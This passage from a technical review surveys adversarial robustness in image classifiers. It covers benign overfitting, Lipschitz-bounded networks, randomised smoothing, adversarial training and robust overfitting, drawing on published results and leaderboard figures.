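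A rough calculation shows how a fit can be accurate on average and still be wrong in narrow spikes. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, noise of variance 1, a few informative features, and a million weak features, each with variance 0.00001, for a total of 10. With so many weak features, each example has a nearly unique pattern of them, and the model fits that example's noise by putting weight on the pattern.

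- The squared length of the weights that fit the noise is about 1,000 · 1/10 = 100.
- On a new input, these weights add about 100 · 0.00001 = 0.001 to the ordinary risk, because the weak features hardly vary.
- With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can add at least 0.1² · 100 = 1 to the risk by moving the input along the weights.

The function in this example has the same slope everywhere, so it has no spikes. It resembles the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described, which also used directions with little variation to fit stray training points. The input dimension here is high, so the main limitation of Peng and Yang's theorem does not apply, and the attacker does not need to reach any training point.

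Without noise, the smallest exact fit is a projection of the true coefficients, so it is never longer than they are and its slope cannot exceed the true function's. Hao and Zhang therefore attribute the divergence to fitted noise. In the noiseless examples of Donhauser and colleagues, interpolation does add some risk, but the added risk stays bounded.

A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients, but Hao and Zhang prove that no penalty strength makes both risks small when, roughly, the true signal extends far enough into the weak features. In that case, a penalty strong enough to suppress the fitted noise also suppresses signal. They report similar results for two-layer networks that stay close to their initial weights during training.

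They present their findings as disproving the idea, suggested by Bubeck and Sellke's work, that overparameterisation should make a benignly overfitted model robust. But Bubeck and Sellke never showed that a large model will be smooth, so the two results are compatible.

### From numbers to classes

Every error counts in regression, but a spike changes a classifier's prediction only if it carries the score across the decision threshold. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, the threshold is one half, and the true probability of class 1 is 0.95 throughout some region. Most training labels there are 1, and fitting them exactly raises the score from 0.95 to 1, further from the threshold. The other 5% are 0, and fitting them exactly takes the score across the threshold. An exact fit to noisy data has a spike at practically every training point, but only the spikes at wrong labels change the predicted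 class.

The height of these spikes is also limited because labels lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithmic growth in Peng and Yang's bound has no direct counterpart here. More data still increase vulnerability up to a point, because they make it more likely that a wrongly labeled training point is within reach. If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label is 5% with one training point in reach, 40% with ten and 99.4% with a hundred. The density theorem for interpolating classifiers is based on this effect.

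Tolerating residuals also has a different effect in classification than in regression, where each increase in δ lowers the spikes a little. In classification, the predicted class changes only when the residual exceeds one half, so a fit that misses a wrong label by 0.4 still predicts the wrong class there, while one that misses it by 0.6 predicts the right class. This threshold is the same however large the dataset is, but it also applies to correct labels, so a fit that misses those by more than one half misclassifies those points.

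Haas and colleagues note that benign overfitting occurs more generally in binary classification than in regression. One plausible reason is that a poor estimate of the score can still give the right class, as in the wave example. However, the small margin then makes an attack easier.

The steep slope that Hao and Zhang found can also occur in classification, depending on how the classifier is trained. In the example with a million weak features, the fitted weights have a length of about 10, so a budget of 0.1 can shift the score by 1, enough to bring a score of 1 to the threshold. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have near-optimal adversarial error under moderate perturbations. This doesn't contradict the regression result, because the data,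 the training method and the measure of error all differ. It does show that the divergence proved for the smallest exact regression fit does not hold for every classifier that fits noise.

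## Training methods that smooth the fitted function, and their results to 2026

Smoothing can protect an image classifier only if a smooth and accurate classifier exists for real photographs and training can find it. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a classifier exists. The evidence on whether training can find one is how accurate the classifiers trained with each method remain under attack.

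### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. The distances below are ℓ∞ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
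| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a smooth and perfectly robust classifier is easy to write down. Its score for class i is the distance from the input to the nearest point of class i, divided by r, and it predicts the class with the lowest score. Moving a point by less than r keeps it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction cannot change. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

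According to the last column, no CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.22 of a training image with a different label, so an attacker limited to perturbations of 0.031 cannot move a test image onto a mislabelled training image. The theorems on fitted label noise rely on that move, so the mechanism they describe cannot operate here.

Yang and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned. Their formula requires the distance to every possible image of a class. With only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which correctly classifies fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images when it compares raw pixels.

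### Penalties on slope and curvature

The most direct way to smooth a network is to penalise the slope of its loss at each training image:

loss(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖²

Yang and colleagues compared this gradient penalty with other methods on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. One of these methods penalises nonlinearity in the loss near each image. The last column of the table gives the largest change in the network's output per unit of ℓ∞ change in the image, within the budget, averaged over test images. All figures are rounded.

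| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, test images | Under attack, training images | Local slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 81% | 21% | 25% | 29 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91% | 22% | 27% | 95 |
| Adversarial training | 84% | 44% | 93% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84% | 49% | 91% | 13 |

Every method that lowered the slope also lowered adversarial error. But adversarial training was twice as accurate under attack as the gradient penalty, even though the two produced nearly the same slope. This is probably because the slope matters only relative to the margin, which a gradient penalty does not widen.

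A penalty at a single point also leaves the loss free to bend away from it. If the loss is flat at an image but has a curvature of 5,000, it rises by ½ · 5,000 · 0.03² = 2.25 over a distance of 0.03. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, therefore penalised the change in the gradient over a short step:

‖∇ loss(x + hz) − ∇ loss(x)‖²

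Here z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly, and h is the step length. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists their CIFAR-10 network at 83.1% clean accuracy and 38.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that the effectiveness of gradient penalties depends heavily on the activation function. Researchers had for some years regarded these penalties as a poor substitute for adversarial training. With smooth activations in place of ReLUs, a vision transformer trained with a gradient penalty reached 52% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 56% for adversarial training, and used 60% as much compute. One explanation is that the slope of a smooth function at an image is a better guide to the slope nearby.

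### Flat gradients that hide errors

Some methods shrink the gradient of the loss without moving the errors further from the input. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of s = 5, the score has a slope of 100, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The decision boundary, where s = 0, is then 5/100 = 0.05 away, and the loss has a slope of 100/(1 + e⁵), or 0.67. If the network multiplies all its scores by 4, the score becomes 20 and its slope 400, so the boundary is still 0.05 away, but the slope of the loss falls below a millionth.

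Training with a penalty on the loss gradient encourages this rescaling. If the scores grow large enough, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that follows the loss gradient has no direction to move in. An attack that follows the score instead still finds the same adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on some form of uninformative gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

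Adversarial training can go wrong in a similar way if it uses a single-step attack. The network can learn a loss surface so curved that the single step misses the errors, which then lie closer to the image or in slightly different directions. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was 74.6% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. Two variants designed to prevent this failure had accuracies of 22.5% and 25.9% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of 52.9% and 58.4%.

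Accuracy against even a many-step attack can overstate robustness. One of the networks was 51.3% accurate against 50 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, but 42.4% accurate against AutoAttack, which includes a method that uses no gradients.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Robustness can also be proved, rather than tested with attacks that may be too weak. A layer that multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix W (WᵀW = I) preserves distances. A network built from such layers and activations that never increase distances has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. By the guarantee given earlier, its prediction at an input with margin m cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of m/√2.

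Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² brings them close to orthogonal but gives no guarantee. A formula that converts any matrix into an orthogonal one makes the bound exact, as does a training algorithm that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, so most of these networks are convolutional.

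The bound is useless if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge them. One suitable loss is max(0, √2 · ε − m), where m is the margin. It is zero once the guaranteed distance reaches the budget ε. At an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, or about 0.42, this requires a margin of 0.6. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 but a boundary only about 0.07 away. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a margin of about 0.34 on the same photograph, and its boundary is guaranteed to be at least 0.24 away.

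In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best published results for this approach. They replaced convolutions with shifts of the image features and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network is guaranteed to classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
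|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, because the true distance to the decision boundary can be longer than the guaranteed distance. The loss of clean accuracy, however, is certain, and on ImageNet it is more than 30 percentage points relative to the best ordinary classifiers.

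On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The Lipschitz constant stayed at 1, so the wider network must have achieved larger margins. Bubeck and Sellke's law would also suggest that larger networks do better, but it concerns fitted noise, which these experiments did not measure.

A guarantee also depends on correct software. Many programs estimate how much a matrix stretches distances by using a method that approaches the true value from below, so the estimate can be too low. If each of 30 layers stretches distances by 1% more than estimated, the claimed safe distance is about 35% too long. Brau and colleagues cite work that exploited a flaw of this general kind. A program certified 98.4% of MNIST's test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance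 than the certificate allowed.

### Averaging predictions over random noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and smooths its predictions. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common class:

f̂(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ has standard deviation σ in every pixel

A theorem by Cohen and colleagues, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate, guarantees this prediction up to an ℓ2 distance of

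(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes, and Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 · 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula is another Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network. In the example, this value has to fall from 1.28 to 0 before the prediction can change. Its slope is at most 2, so the input has to move a distance of at least 0.64.

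In practice, p₁ has to be estimated. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image, with a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee. If 9,000 copies agree, p₁ is at least about 0.89 at that level of risk, and the radius shrinks to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.6.

Averaging is very effective against narrow pockets. In the earlier unit square with 500 pockets of radius 0.001, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, a noisy copy of an input at the centre of a pocket has a 0.056% chance of landing in that pocket. All 500 pockets together can account for at most 28% of the votes, however close together they are. The smoothed classifier is therefore right everywhere in the square except near the true boundary between the classes, and its guaranteed radius at a typical input is about 0.09, three times the attacker's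 budget.

Averaging does not move a flat boundary that lies too close to the data. Gaussian noise pushes an input towards a flat boundary as often as away from it, so the majority vote always matches the original prediction. The tilted boundary u + 25v = 0 from the earlier example would therefore stay where it is. Training on noisy inputs would move it, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the variance of v from 0.0001 to 0.0101. The effect would be nearly the same as that of adversarial training in that example.

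Hedayatnia and colleagues note that averaging an ordinary network's predictions over noisy copies of an input works poorly without retraining, because the network misclassifies too many of the copies. Averaging should work if the network had only narrow pockets, but its failure is weak evidence against them because the noise is so strong. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example.

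The usual remedy is to remove most of the noise with a second network before classifying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this with a ready-made image generator in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). On ImageNet they certified 71% of test images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with 83% clean accuracy, and 54% at a budget of 1, with 77% clean accuracy. The second result is far better than the Lipschitz-bounded network's 22.4%. However, it relies on classifiers trained on more data and on thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

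Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoised images drift further from the originals as the noise increases. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most after denoising, then trained the classifier on the resulting denoised images. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so even this method gains from a form of adversarial training.

### Adversarial training and the current scores

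Adversarial training smooths the loss only near the training examples and only as far as the budget ε:

minimise the average over training examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the method gives no guarantee, but it has produced the highest measured robustness. The table gives the most robust model Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026 for each dataset and budget, with its accuracy under AutoAttack. The newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

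| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four models use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a robust network's features after training. This can also flatten gradients, so these scores may depend more than most on the quality of the attack. The gain over plain adversarial training is small. Brau and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network without this step reached 74% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

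### Overfitting within adversarial training

Adversarial training overfits much more visibly than ordinary training. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained a network on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and measured its error under a ten-step attack. The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern in a ResNet-18, whose accuracy on attacked test images peaks just after epoch 100 and then drops.

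Stopping at the best epoch avoids the rise. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping matched nearly all the gains other researchers had claimed for more elaborate versions of adversarial training. None of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried, including weight penalties and data augmentation, did significantly better by itself.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced this overfitting to particular training images. They ranked CIFAR-10's training images by their average loss under attack over the whole of training. The easiest images looked much alike, while the hardest were varied and included some that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled. The team then adversarially trained ResNet-18s on subsets of 10,000 images. The error on attacked test images rose late in training when the subset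 was random, but not when it held the easiest images. Adversarial training failed altogether on the hardest images, although ordinary training on them still gave reasonable test accuracy.

When Liu and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. The loss on the hardest groups fell fastest late in training, as the error on attacked test images was rising. They also proved that a network needs a larger Lipschitz constant to fit harder examples under attack, and that the required constant grows with the attack budget. The overfitting explanation thus applies to a real network, though the hard examples need not be mislabelled. Adding harder images to the training set still improved the networks if training stopped early.

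The late rise is only part of the overfitting. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93% of training images and 44% of test images, while the ordinary network withstood none on either. The ordinary network has errors next to both training and test images, so its vulnerability is not a failure to generalise from one to the other. Adversarial training removes most of the errors next to training images, and the vulnerability that remains is largely a failure to generalise.

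### Valid inputs that training did not cover

If adversarial training mainly protects the area around training images, test images far from any training image should be easier to attack. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, using a network's internal features. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often as this distance grew. The correlation is strong but does not show that distance is the cause, since unusual images may also be close to the true boundary between classes.

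Zhang and colleagues also made new valid inputs by lowering the contrast of MNIST digits and sometimes brightening the background. The network's accuracy on the altered digits stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%, but attacks succeeded far more often. The table covers the runs in which they reduced the ℓ∞ budget in line with the contrast. The fourth column, calculated from their settings, shows the brightest value an attacker can give a background pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

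| Contrast | Background value | Budget | Brightest background within reach | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Attack success follows the fourth column almost perfectly, and the runs with the full budget of 0.3 fit the same curve. During training, attackers could brighten a black background to at most 0.30. The network seems to have learned to ignore background values up to about that level, but not much higher. Madry and colleagues, who trained the network, had noticed that its first layer acts as a brightness threshold.

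Zhang and colleagues described the altered digits as lying in "blind spots" far from the training data. But they also found that changing the contrast hardly altered the digits' distances to the training images, so distance does not explain this result well. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training made the network insensitive only to the changes it had seen. Training on digits with varied contrast would probably fix this weakness. But photographs vary in too many ways to list. Zhang and colleagues estimated that about half of CIFAR-10's test images are already in blind spots.

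### More data at the same smoothness

Researchers can use Lipschitz-bounded networks to separate the effect of data from the effect of smoothness. Hu and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks below, which all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also trained some of them on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ2 0.14 | Certified, ℓ2 0.42 |
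|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger network was more accurate on clean images but had lower certified accuracy at the larger budget. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which a bound on the slope evidently does not prevent. Training the same 256-million-parameter network with added synthetic images raised certified accuracy at the larger budget by 11.6 percentage points. The bound on the slope was the same, so the gain came from larger margins on unseen images.

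Smoothing therefore works best on errors in narrow regions and on steep stretches of the function near the training images. More training data does more to reduce errors around unseen images, but progress is slow. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network with 74% accuracy under attack used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The same work predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

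Robust models still lose considerable clean accuracy. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. At the weaker ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the loss was 4.0 points. Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation imply that a smooth function can avoid such losses at these budgets. The synthetic images also raised the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network by 3.2 points, so at least part of the loss comes from having too little data.
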